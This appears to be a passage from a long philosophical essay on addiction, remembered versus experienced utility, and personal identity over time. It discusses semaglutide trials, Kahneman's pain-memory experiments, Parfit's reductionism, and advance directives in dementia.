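If the craving has no claim of its own, a drug that removes it wrongs no one inside her, though it might still change what she herself cares about. Semaglutide (Ozempic, Wegovy) is a diabetes and obesity drug that mimics the gut hormone GLP-1. Öz (2026) reports in *Ozempic-Like Drugs Could Have a Surprising Effect on Alcohol Cravings* that some people on such drugs barely want a drink they would normally enjoy.

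The trials are encouraging but mixed:

- **Exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug.** *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* describes a 26-week trial with 127 patients, of whom only 58 finished. The drug didn't improve the main drinking outcome overall, though it weakened the brain's response to pictures of alcohol.
- **Weekly semaglutide at low doses.** In a trial that *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reviews, people with alcohol use disorder drank less in the laboratory, had fewer drinks on the days they drank, and reported less craving.
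- **Weekly semaglutide at a higher dose.** HealthDay's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists May Be Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) reports a Danish trial with 108 people who had both alcohol use disorder and obesity. The share of days on which they drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points on the drug and by 26.4 on placebo.
- **Semaglutide tablets.** CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026), a university press release, announces fewer heavy drinking days and less daily craving among 50 adults over eight weeks. Hedrih (2026), in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, apparently describing the same trial, adds that it missed its main target, because participants drank on as many days as before.

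People who volunteer for a trial often cut down even without the drug, and the placebo group in Denmark improved a lot. It is also unclear how the drugs work. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* leaves open whether they act on the brain's reward systems, help through weight loss, or make drinking unpleasant. A psychiatrist in HealthDay's *Ozempic Can Curb Cravings in Alcohol Use Disorder, Landmark Trial Finds* (2026) suggests that patients may get less pleasure from alcohol, which would mean the drug reduces liking as well as wanting.

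The difference matters to the patient. Suppose a similar drug reduced only the smoker's wanting, and she took it because she judged smoking bad for her. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, this would lower v, the temptation, and leave u unchanged. An evening with cigarettes in the house would then be worth 10 to her instead of 5, and her friend wouldn't have to hide them. Such a drug would clearly serve her. If it also took away pleasures she valued, such as a good meal, that would be a real loss, though she might still think the drug worth taking.

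A man who has always thought wine with friends one of the good things in his life takes semaglutide to lose weight. A few months later he no longer wants the wine and says he doesn't miss it. His doctor shouldn't give that too much weight, because the drug may have caused his indifference as well as his abstinence. Schelling had similar doubts about Ahab's thanks. The man is still the same person, with the same friends and memories, and he can stop taking the drug. But he has lost something he valued and never asked to lose, so his doctor should have told him beforehand that this might happen.

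## The experiencing self and the remembering self

Even if the friend knew exactly how much the smoker enjoyed each cigarette, he would still need a way to add those moments up, and he may not be able to rely on her memory for that. People sometimes remember a longer pain as milder than a shorter one, and choose to repeat the longer one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came to describe such cases as a conflict between two selves. The experiencing self lives through each moment, while the remembering self judges the episode afterwards and decides what to do next.

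### Utility felt, remembered and chosen

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argue that researchers can measure utility in Jeremy Bentham's 1789 sense of pleasure and pain separately from utility in the modern sense. They call the modern notion *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. *Instant utility*, or moment utility, is how good or bad an experience feels at a given moment, which is close to liking in Berridge and Robinson's sense. *Remembered utility* is the person's later judgement of a whole episode. *Total utility* is the amount of pleasure or pain in the episode, which an observer has to calculate from its instant utility at each moment.

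In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him, although only one of them hurts him.

### Adding up the moments

The proposed rule is that total utility is the sum of instant utility over time:

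total utility = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is the instant utility at time t and T is the length of the episode. With ratings taken every few minutes, this just means multiplying each rating by the time it covers and adding the results. Kahneman and colleagues derive the rule from assumptions about when one episode is better than another:

1. Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad makes no difference.
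2. Making any moment better never makes the whole episode worse.
3. Replacing part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.
4. Raising two episodes by the same amount for the same length of time doesn't change which is better.

The first three assumptions allow some rescaling of the ratings before they are added, so that a pain of 8 might count as more than twice as bad as a pain of 4. The fourth removes the need for rescaling. The rule also requires a true zero point and a scale that keeps its meaning over time, and Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the scale's meaning would hold between infancy and adulthood.

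They defend the third assumption on the grounds that the order and date of the moments don't matter once the ratings include all the effects of earlier moments. For example, a long afternoon walk is less attractive to someone who spent the morning playing tennis, but the tennis will already have lowered the walk's instant utility. Someone who discounts the future gives extra weight to a cigarette now, but the sum of her pleasures and pains is the same whenever anyone calculates it.

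### More pain, better memory

Memory seems to follow a different rule. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past episode by roughly the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end. A related finding, *duration neglect*, is that the episode's length has little effect on that judgment.

In an experiment by Carol Varey and Kahneman (1992), people read discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. Two of the series were 2, 5, 8 and 2, 5, 8, 4. If each rating covers five minutes, the scores are as follows:

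| Ratings | Length | Total discomfort | Average of peak and end | Average of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 minutes | 75 | 8 | 5 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 20 minutes | 95 | 6 | 4.75 |

The longer series contained everything in the shorter one plus five more unpleasant minutes, yet people judged it much less bad. Across all the series, the peak and the end together accounted for 94 percent of the variation in their judgements. Adding duration explained only another 3 percent.

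### Hands in cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested whether people would make the same mistake about their own pain. Each of 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, he held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters secretly warmed the water by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, but most students felt less pain as the water warmed. All the students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

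Twenty-two of the 32 students, or 69 percent, chose the longer trial. The students had recorded their discomfort on a dial, and those who felt it ease during the extra half-minute were more likely to choose the longer trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points out of 14, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In case the dial had drawn attention to the final moments, the researchers repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

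Seventeen of the original students correctly said that this trial had lasted longer. On average, however, the students said that it caused less discomfort overall, which can't be right. One of them muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

Kahneman and colleagues think the students did not accept the extra pain for the sake of a better memory, because nobody mentioned such an advantage and every student took his hand out as soon as he could. In unpublished experiments, people who saw hypothetical versions of the two trials side by side almost always preferred the shorter one. So the students probably wanted less pain and were wrong about which trial would involve less.

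### Two colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, often while the patient is awake. In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied 154 people having this procedure and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Patients rated their pain during the procedure and judged the total pain afterwards. For colonoscopy, the average of the worst and final ratings correlated at 0.67 with the later judgement. Duration correlated with it at only 0.03, although some procedures took 4 minutes and others more than an hour. Doctors' views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic also had almost nothing to do with how long the procedure had lasted.

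These correlations couldn't show that changing the ending would change the memory, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes after the examination before removing it. The patients didn't know about this, and the doctors opened their instructions only at the final stage, so they couldn't have treated the two groups differently before then.

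Patients with the prolonged ending reported less pain in the last three minutes, 1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale. Afterwards they rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9 in the other group, and ranked it slightly better against experiences such as a visit to the dentist. So the ending affected how patients remembered the procedure, but not by much.

The researchers hoped that a better memory would bring more people back for later examinations, which can prevent deaths from cancer. Over about five years, 53 percent of the prolonged group and 48 percent of the other group returned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and its findings, the odds of returning were 41 percent higher in the prolonged group (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 96). The adjustment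 is reasonable because, by chance, more people in the other group had already had a colonoscopy, and such people return more often. But the researchers chose the three factors because they turned out to predict returning, and the interval barely excludes no effect. The evidence that a gentler ending changes what patients do is much weaker than the evidence that it changes what they remember.

### Later tests of the rule

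In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results from studies of this kind. Peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with later judgements (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), while duration had essentially no correlation with them. But the average of all the moments predicted judgements about as well as the peak and end did. In the randomised trial, average pain had been a better predictor than either the worst or the final pain on its own.

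This makes it uncertain whether memory depends specially on the peak and the end. In the drilling example, the extra five minutes also lower the plain average, from 5 to 4.75. An experiment could distinguish the two rules by having the extra minutes rate 6 instead of 4. The average of peak and end would still fall, from 8 to 7, so people should remember the longer episode as better if they follow that rule. The plain average would rise to 5.25, so people who follow that rule should remember the longer episode as worse. Under either rule, though, an episode isn't worse just because it lasts longer, so people who followed either could choose more pain.

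Tests outside the laboratory have given mixed results. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed more than 130,000 reports of well-being from 1,889 people in everyday life. Peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence on how people later judged the period, but this depended on the wording of the question and on whether a "peak" meant a moment, a day or a week. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tried to repeat a finding that people are less pleased with a good gift followed by a mediocre one than with the good gift alone. They found no such effect in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. Kahneman and colleagues had warned in 1997 that their own evidence came from short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout and in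 which people were passive. Unlike a colonoscopy, most of what people remember about their lives does not fit that description.

### The case for the experiencing self

Pain hurts even if the person later forgets it. If Ahab's sailors had been able to give him a drug to make him forget the cauterising, his pleas would have mattered just as much. The remembering self also has an unfair advantage, because people decide what to do next by consulting their memories of moments that are already over. An outside observer who added up how each moment felt could correct for this.

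Kahneman and colleagues suspect that duration neglect helps explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction. These addicts may remember the intense pleasures and overlook how much longer the mild misery lasted. If that is true of the smoker, her fond memory of smoking is poor evidence of how smoking has actually felt to her.

They conclude that the experiments weaken one common argument against interfering with people's choices, which is that people generally know what is good for them. They accept that freedom may still be valuable in itself, and that those who interfere may abuse their power. They also apply their rule only where someone has already judged that how an experience feels is what matters. It is much harder to make that judgement about a career or a marriage than about cold water.

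### A life as more than a sum

The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that adding up a person's well-being at each moment can't measure how well their life goes. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success with one that begins in bliss and ends in misery. Even if the two contain equal amounts of well-being, most people think the improving life is better. A sum can't explain this, because the total is the same in any order.

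But people's intuitions about whole lives may have the same flaw as the students' memories. Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi (2001) asked people to rate the life of a fictional woman who died suddenly after many very happy years. Other people read about the same life with five more years that were pleasant but less happy, and rated it worse. Few of them would advise a happy woman to die early rather than live five more years that were merely pleasant. Perhaps the improving life appeals to people mainly because it has a good ending.

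This reply doesn't work against another of Velleman's examples. A couple have ten bad years of marriage. In one version they divorce, and each marries someone else happily. In the other they learn from their troubles and become happy together. The moments and the endings can be equally good in both versions, but the ten years were wasted in the first, while in the second they helped the couple become happy. Velleman concludes that later events can change what an earlier misfortune contributes to a life. His argument doesn't require the stronger claim, made by some philosophers, that the self is a story of this kind. He thinks that a person has an interest in how each moment goes and another in how her life goes as a whole, and that neither reduces to the other.

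People also care about having done things. A mountaineer may be cold, frightened and exhausted for most of a climb and still be right to think it worthwhile. The remembering self doesn't account for this, because she wants to have reached the summit, not merely to remember reaching it. A drug that gave her a false memory of the summit wouldn't give her what she wants.

The experiencing self also can't decide anything, because at each moment it includes only what the person feels then. A student with his hand in the water may want to take it out, but he can't compare 60 seconds with 90 from that feeling alone. Somebody has to make that comparison from outside the moment, using records of what he felt and a rule for adding them up. Letting the experiencing self decide therefore means letting an observer decide based on the person's feelings.

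### Kahneman's change of mind

In the late 1990s Kahneman thought the sum of moments was the right measure of happiness. By the time he wrote *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he no longer thought it could measure well-being by itself. He asked readers to imagine that after their next holiday someone would destroy all their photographs and give them a drug to erase every memory of it. Many people say they would then choose a different holiday, and some say they wouldn't go at all. Kahneman admitted that he identified with his remembering self, and that "the experiencing self, who does my living, is like a stranger to me".

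Research on people's goals also influenced Kahneman. In 1976, about 12,000 students at selective American colleges said how important becoming rich was to them. Some twenty years later, income made much more difference to life satisfaction among those who had wanted money than among those who hadn't. Kahneman concluded that an account of well-being must consider both what people want and how they feel as they live, but he didn't say how much weight each should have.

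In a 2018 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, Kahneman went further, saying that people don't seem to want to maximise happiness as he had defined it, and instead want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives. They could be seeking the wrong thing, but his claim makes it harder to say that someone who gives up pleasant hours for an achievement has only made a mistake about her own happiness.

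### Whether either self has preferences

The experiencing self has no lasting goals, because each feeling is about the present, and it cannot work towards anything later. Its claim rests entirely on the last of the three tests, since pain plainly matters morally. But the pain is the patient's, and we can explain why the doctor should keep the colonoscopy short without supposing that a second sufferer was present.

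The remembering self looks more like an agent because it seems to make plans and carry them out. Yet the students planned to avoid pain, and they would have had the same aim if their memories had been accurate. Most people drop the preference for more pain once they see the two trials side by side. A self with its own aims would presumably keep them after learning the facts, so in this case "remembering self" seems to be a name for a faulty estimate. The mountaineer would still want to reach the summit if she knew all the facts, but that is her wish during the climb as much as afterwards.

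That also helps with a problem about consent that Kahneman and colleagues raise. Patients would probably refuse a longer, more painful procedure if a doctor offered it only to leave them with a better memory. After going through both versions, most would probably choose the longer one again. The researchers don't know which preference should count. But the doctor can tell patients beforehand that the longer version adds some mild pain and tends to leave a slightly better memory. A patient who dreads these examinations may accept so that he can face the next one. He isn't making the students' mistake, because he knows the extra minutes add pain and has a reason to accept them.

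## Parfit's account of persons and the claims of future selves

The patient who accepts extra pain for the sake of his next examination assumes, as anyone would, that he will be the one having it. The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that this fact matters in the way people suppose. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that what matters in staying alive is a set of connections, many of which weaken over the years. A person may then have less reason to care about himself in old age than about himself next week.

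The dispute is about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. A white billiard ball painted red is still the same ball. Likewise, a man who says that marriage will make him a different person still expects to exist after the wedding.

### Persons without souls

Parfit's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is not a separately existing entity, such as a soul, over and above a brain, a body and a series of physical and mental events.
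2. So a person's identity over time just consists in physical and psychological continuity.
3. If one person divided into two, his relation to each of them would contain everything that ordinary survival contains, but he couldn't be identical with both.
4. So what matters in survival is the continuity, not the identity.

Parfit calls the view in the first two steps reductionism. On this view people exist, just as France exists, although France's existence involves nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Reductionism also implies that questions about identity may lack an answer. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule determines whether this is the old club, someone who knows what the members did knows everything there is to know.

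Most people think that the question "Would the resulting person be me?" must have a yes-or-no answer, however strange the operation. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit (1999) argues that they could be right only if each person's existence involved some simple substance, like the soul Descartes believed in, and that no such substances exist.

Parfit thinks there could have been evidence for souls. A Japanese woman might claim to remember life as a Celtic warrior and tell archaeologists where she had buried a bracelet. If they found it, and thousands of similar claims also proved correct, people would have some reason to believe in souls. Nobody has such evidence. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm insisted that the question of whether someone is still the same person has a definite answer even when none of the normal criteria can settle it. But if a soul leaves no trace,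 a new one could replace a person's soul without anyone noticing, and it is hard to see why anyone should believe in it.

### Continuity and its critics

The second premise needs an account of continuity. Psychological connectedness is the number and strength of direct links between a person at two times, such as memories, intentions that she later carries out, and lasting beliefs and traits. Parfit counts connectedness as strong if, from one day to the next, a person has at least half as many direct links as nearly every actual person has. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of sixty may have few direct links with herself at twenty, but she has many with herself yesterday, who had many with herself the day before, and so on. Connectedness therefore comes in degrees and fades over time, even when continuity spans a whole life.

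Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, objected that memory can't make someone the same person, because remembering an experience presupposes that it was one's own. Parfit answers with a wider notion, quasi-memory, which doesn't presuppose this. A person quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, she or someone else had it, and it caused her apparent memory in the right way.

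Bernard Williams's objection is more troubling. A surgeon tells his prisoner that he will torture her and, during the torture, wipe her memories and then give her Napoleon's memories and character. Most people in her place would still dread all of the pain. That suggests she survives as long as her brain keeps supporting consciousness, whatever happens to her psychology. Parfit breaks the surgery into a long series of tiny changes. It is hard to believe that any one of them would end her existence, but the same reasoning would show that a heap of sand is still a heap when one grain is left. If the surgeon gradually replaced her cells as well, Parfit thinks that in some middle cases the question of whether she survived would have no answer.

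The philosopher Eric Olson rejects the psychological account. He thinks each of us is a human animal, which began as an embryo and may end in a vegetative state. An animal is certainly sitting in the reader's chair, and it has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If the reader is something other than that animal, then there are two thinkers in the chair.

Transplants are the awkward case for Olson. If surgeons move a woman's cerebrum, the upper part of her brain, into another body, his view implies that she is the animal they leave behind, and that the recipient who remembers her life is someone else. Mitrouchev and Buonomo cite the reply that this is hard to believe. But even if Olson is right, before the operation she would surely still care more about what happened to the recipient than about the body left without a cerebrum. Her identity would then stay with that body while most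 of what she cared about went with the recipient, which is very close to what Parfit wants to show.

### Dividing one person into two

Parfit imagines that he is an identical triplet. An accident fatally injures his body and his brothers' brains, and surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother's body. Both people who wake up remember his life, have his character and believe that they are him.

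If only one half had survived the operation, he would have survived too, since people have lived through strokes and injuries that put half the brain out of action. So it is odd to say that he dies because both halves survive. As Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" But he can't be one of the two people and not the other, because nothing distinguishes them. Nor can he be both, because they are two people, who could later meet as strangers and play tennis against each other. Parfit concludes that the best description is that he is neither, and that this hardly matters. He puts it in a formula:

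PI = R + U

Here PI is personal identity, R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and U is uniqueness, meaning that R holds between a present person and only one future person. A second survivor doesn't change the original person's relation to the first, so U can't add much value. Someone who regards division as death is mistakenly treating two survivors as if there were none.

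David Lewis tried to preserve the link between identity and what matters in survival by saying that two people had shared the one body all along. Parfit thinks this distorts the idea of a person too much. A simpler objection to Parfit is that uniqueness matters because much of what people want from survival depends on it. For example, both survivors would want to finish the same book and live with the same woman. Parfit accepts that such conflicts may make division somewhat worse than ordinary survival, but not nearly as bad as death.

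Parfit also admits that surgeons will probably never be able to divide the lower brain. He says this doesn't matter, because the obstacle is only technical. He may be right, but people formed their attitudes to survival in a world where nobody divides, so their reactions to this case may be an unreliable guide to what they should care about in their own lives.

### One body and one life

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes someone the same subject of experience over time, but she denies that this settles how a person should regard their own future.

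Suppose the two halves of someone's brain disagreed about what to do, and each sent different orders to the limbs. Neither would achieve anything. They share one body, so they have to agree on an action. A person also deliberates as if she stood above her desires and chose among them for reasons, and she identifies with the principles by which she chooses. The need to act therefore makes her one agent at any given time, whether or not she has a soul.

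Korsgaard extends this over time. Careers and friendships take years, and even a trivial action extends some way into the future, so an agent who existed only for the present moment could hardly choose anything. She reverses the usual view that people lead one life because they are one person: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Parfit compares a person to a nation, but she prefers to compare a person to a state, which exists only once its citizens have adopted a way of resolving conflicts and planning together.

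She also thinks some connections count more than others. A belief that someone has examined and endorsed is more their own than one left over from childhood. A man who decides to overcome his cowardice and takes a pill to do it can remain the same person, but a change that others impose on him may break the continuity that matters. By this standard, the man who lost his taste for wine on semaglutide is a mixed case, because he chose to take the drug but didn't choose that effect.

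Korsgaard's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the smoker's two requests come from two agents. The woman at breakfast and the woman at nine share the same lungs and are raising the same children. But the argument shows only that she needs some way to resolve the conflict, not which side should win. It also explains concern about future plans better than concern about future pain. A woman who will need a painful operation next year has reason to dread it even if it won't interrupt any of her plans.

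### Caring less about old age

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a rational person would care as much about her feelings a year from now as about her feelings in the next minute, if she could be equally sure of them. Parfit disagrees. He argues that if connectedness is one of her two reasons for special concern about her future, she can rationally care less about times when she will be less connected to her present self. For example, she may care less about a day of pain in forty years than about one tomorrow.

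This is a kind of discounting, but it depends on connectedness rather than on time itself, and it would rarely make a difference over short periods. Parfit says he is not much more closely connected to himself tomorrow than to himself next month. So his argument doesn't justify present bias, and it gives no reason to treat the smoker at breakfast and the smoker at nine as different selves.

Parfit accepts the obvious reply that every part of a woman's future is equally hers, but he thinks it is trivial. In one sense all of a man's relatives are equally his relatives, even the birds outside his window, with whom he shares a remote ancestor. This does not entitle the birds to an equal share of his estate.

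A better reply is that reduced connectedness might matter only in extreme cases, such as the Napoleon surgery. Parfit calls this indefensible because connectedness is one of the grounds for concern. But that mostly restates his view, and some grounds work as thresholds. For example, a student passes an exam because of her marks, but a higher mark doesn't make her any more of a graduate. Parfit also admits that he can't refute a more extreme view, on which people without souls have no reason for special concern about their own futures.

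### Wronging a later self

Parfit considers a boy who starts smoking, knowing that it may give him a painful early death fifty years later and hardly caring. On Parfit's view, the boy may not be irrational, but he is doing something morally wrong. His later self is like a member of a future generation, who has no vote and can't defend himself, and people ought not to do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. Parfit adds that if great imprudence is seriously wrong, others should prevent it, even by coercion.

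The boy's conduct resembles harming someone else in one respect, since an old man will suffer for pleasures that he may barely remember. But harming another person is wrong partly because the victim hasn't agreed to it, and the old man is continuous with someone who did agree. The dispute is over how far the boy's agreement counts as the old man's, and reductionism suggests that it does to some degree. The resemblance is therefore partial, and it becomes closer the more the person has changed.

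A later self in this sense does better on the three tests than a time-slice self. It may last for decades, pursue aims that the boy never had, and change its plans when something blocks them. Its suffering clearly matters. For a reductionist, whether that suffering is bad for the later self as well as for the whole person is largely a question of how to describe one set of facts. Moral theories often need a more definite answer. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, points out that Parfit later defended theories, including a form of contractualism, that seem to rely on the determinate notion of a person he had earlier put in doubt.

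Parfit's account gives the smoker's friend a reason to keep the cigarettes that is unrelated to breakfast, because he might be protecting the woman the smoker will be at seventy. But one cigarette will hardly harm her, and Parfit accepts the usual objections to interference: people learn from their own mistakes, and outsiders often can't tell what is a mistake.

### Felt connection and patience

Psychologists have tested whether people who feel closer to their future selves are more patient. In an early study, Shane Frederick reported in 2003 that people's ratings of their similarity to their future selves did not predict how steeply they discounted future money.

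Later studies did find a link between feeling connected to one's future self and being patient. In 2009 Hal Hershfield and colleagues showed people pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and asked which pair best represented their present and future selves. Those who chose more overlap discounted future rewards less and had saved more. That could be because richer people have more stable lives. In 2011 Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky tested the cause more directly. They told some graduating students that graduation changes a person's core identity, and told others that it doesn't. The students told to expect change were less willing to wait for a larger reward.

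In another experiment from 2011, Hershfield and colleagues used virtual reality to show some people an aged version of themselves in a mirror. They put an average of $172 of an imaginary $1,000 into a retirement account, while people who saw themselves at their present age put in $80. The study was small and involved no real money, and seeing an aged face may simply have reminded people of retirement. Bartels and Urminsky found in 2015 that feeling connected to the future reduced spending mainly when people were also thinking about what they would be giving up.

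Together the experiments suggest that feeling connected to one's future self has some influence on patience. They can't show whether people who feel little connection are right to care less about their future selves. Such people may correctly perceive that the links are weak, or they may be failing to imagine themselves later in life. If a photograph altered to make them look older can change the feeling in a few minutes, imagination probably has a good deal to do with it.

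### A contented patient and her directive

Dementia weakens the psychological links between a person's earlier and later selves. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed peanut butter sandwiches, painted much the same picture every day and turned the pages of a novel in no particular order. He thought her one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if such a woman had signed a directive, while competent, refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed after becoming demented. She might, for example, now have pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure.

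Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) for following Margo's advance directive. People have experiential interests, in enjoying what they do, and critical interests, in their lives going well by their own standards. Margo still has experiential interests, but in his view her dementia leaves her unable to form opinions about her life as a whole. He held that only the earlier Margo could judge whether years of dementia would spoil that life, and that respecting her autonomy means respecting her earlier judgement.

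The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that the doctors have a living patient who enjoys her days and has not asked to die. People who sign directives usually know little about what dementia will be like for them, and once they are ill they can't revise their decision in light of experience. Drawing on Parfit's work, Dresser had also argued that if few links remain between signer and patient, the signer is deciding for someone close to being another person.

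Parfit says that a person may gradually cease to exist before her heart stops, and he sees no moral reason to keep it beating if she is in an incurable coma. But Margo isn't in a coma, and her pleasure and distress still matter. Dresser's argument becomes more convincing, and Dworkin's less so, the more good experiences a patient has left to lose. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska adds that some patients with Alzheimer's still value things, such as being useful to others, when they can no longer plan for them. For those patients, Dworkin is wrong to assume that only the signer has convictions.

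A Dutch court faced a harder version. A 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's had written that she wanted euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home for people with dementia, but also that she wanted it at her own request, when she thought the time was right. In the home she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes that it was too soon. In 2016 a doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. She stirred during the procedure, and relatives held her down while the doctor finished. The court acquitted the doctor of murder in 2019.

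In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. It ruled that a doctor may act on an earlier written request for euthanasia when advanced dementia has left a patient unable to express her will, if the other legal conditions are met, including unbearable suffering. The ruling therefore doesn't support the earlier self's claim in Margo's case, because a directive alone is not enough to justify ending the life of someone who seems content.

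Since 30 October 2024, people in Quebec with a serious and incurable illness that will take away their capacity to consent have also been able to request medical aid in dying in advance. They must describe the signs that should trigger it. When those signs appear, the patient can receive aid only if a professional judges that she is suffering unbearably, and the professional must respect any refusal. Under this compromise, the earlier self can ask for death but can't get it if the present self resists or is happy.

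### Choices that change what one values

Healthy people also make decisions for a future self with different values. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that having a first child may be such a decision. A woman can't know what it is like to be this child's parent until she is one, and becoming a parent may change what she cares about. She therefore can't decide simply by estimating how much she would value the outcome. Paul suggests that she ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

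The woman could consult other parents, but many of them have already changed in the same way, so their approval has the same weakness as Ahab's thanks. Richard Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves, but she still has to decide how much.

Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will one day inherit large estates. To guard against a change in his ideals, he signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. By middle age he has lost his ideals and does beg her. She may feel that she made the promise to the young man, and that the man now asking can't release her from it.

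The smoker's friend is in a similar position, but his case for keeping the promise is weaker. The smoker has only changed her mind since breakfast, while the Russian changed over decades in what he regarded as essential to himself, and the land was meant to benefit the peasants as well.

### Whether a theory of persistence can settle the matter

Mitrouchev and Buonomo think that economists should find out what makes someone the same individual over time before they ask which of his preferences has authority. The four answers they compare are psychological links, physical links, the story a person tells about himself, and social links. They find problems with all four, but they argue that a correct answer would favour some ethical rules over others. If psychological links make a person persist, for instance, a rule based on his preferences has an advantage over one based on social norms.

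They illustrate this with John, who first wants to continue his academic career and later wants to leave and travel the world. They suggest that, on the psychological account, one might say he rationally preferred the career and made a mistake by leaving. On the account based on stories, each choice could be best for him at the time he made it. On the social account, one could argue that travelling was best throughout, if he felt pressure to leave academic life and his personal values also favoured leaving. They acknowledge that they don't establish which choice is best for John.

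The theory of persistence does little to determine which preference should count here. John's memories and intentions connect him to both preferences, so psychological continuity can't single out the career. The account favours the career only by adding the word "rational", which needs its own defence. The social account likewise needs a further assumption about whether John's own values should prevail over the habits of those around him. On all four accounts, the smoker is the same person at breakfast and at nine, so none of them determines which request her friend should follow.

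A theory of persistence could matter more in Margo's case. If the patient is a different person from the signer, the directive no longer has the authority of a decision about one's own life, although one person can have authority over another's treatment, as parents do over a young child's. If they are the same person, the directive might still not bind the doctors, since people are normally free to change their minds. The doctors would still have to decide how much the signer's convictions should count against the patient's enjoyment of her life.

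## The self as a story or a prediction

On one account, John is still the same man after he leaves academic life because of the story he tells about himself. But philosophers who link selves with stories make different claims. Daniel Dennett thinks that a self is a useful fiction. Marya Schechtman thinks that a person's life story helps make her who she is, but not that the person is fictional. Other philosophers and neuroscientists put less weight on stories and identify the self with the brain's model of whatever causes its own states. If any of these views is right, the smoker's friend may be trying to discover a preference that the smoker hasn't yet formed.

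### Dennett's useful fiction

Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compares the self to a centre of gravity. A metal ring behaves as if all its weight were at its centre of gravity, a point in the middle of the hole where there is no metal. The point has no mass or colour, and nobody could find it by taking the ring apart, but it has an exact role in physics, and engineers use it to work out when the ring will tip over. Dennett calls a centre of gravity a theorist's fiction. In his view, people make sense of complicated behaviour, including their own, by supposing that a single character is behind it.

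In *Artifactual selves*, Dennett (2016) replies to Lynne Rudder Baker's criticism of this view that a fiction of this kind isn't an illusion. He classes it with dollars, poems and software, which are abstractions that depend on physical things. In *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, Sebo (2013) thinks the analogy works better with a centre of psychological gravity than with one of narrative gravity. That seems an improvement, since people's stories about themselves are often wrong.

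Dennett also imagines a machine that writes novels about a character called Gilbert, whose adventures resemble the machine's own, though nobody inside the machine is Gilbert. David Velleman replied in *The Self as Narrator* (2005) that such a story need not be fictional. If the machine writes that Gilbert is about to leave the room, and then leaves because it wrote this, the story is true.

A resolution can work in the same way. When the smoker says at breakfast that she is quitting, she is partly reporting what she wants and partly giving herself something to live up to. Her friend can hold her to it even if her self is an abstraction, just as a bank can collect a debt even though dollars are an abstraction.

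### Schechtman and Strawson on life stories

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Schechtman asks which actions, experiences and traits are a person's own. She answers that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as unfolding stories, in which the present makes sense in light of the past and the expected future. A person needn't recite her story, but she must be able to explain parts of it when asked. The story must also roughly fit the facts, so a man who claims today to have fought at Waterloo is mistaken, even if his story is coherent.

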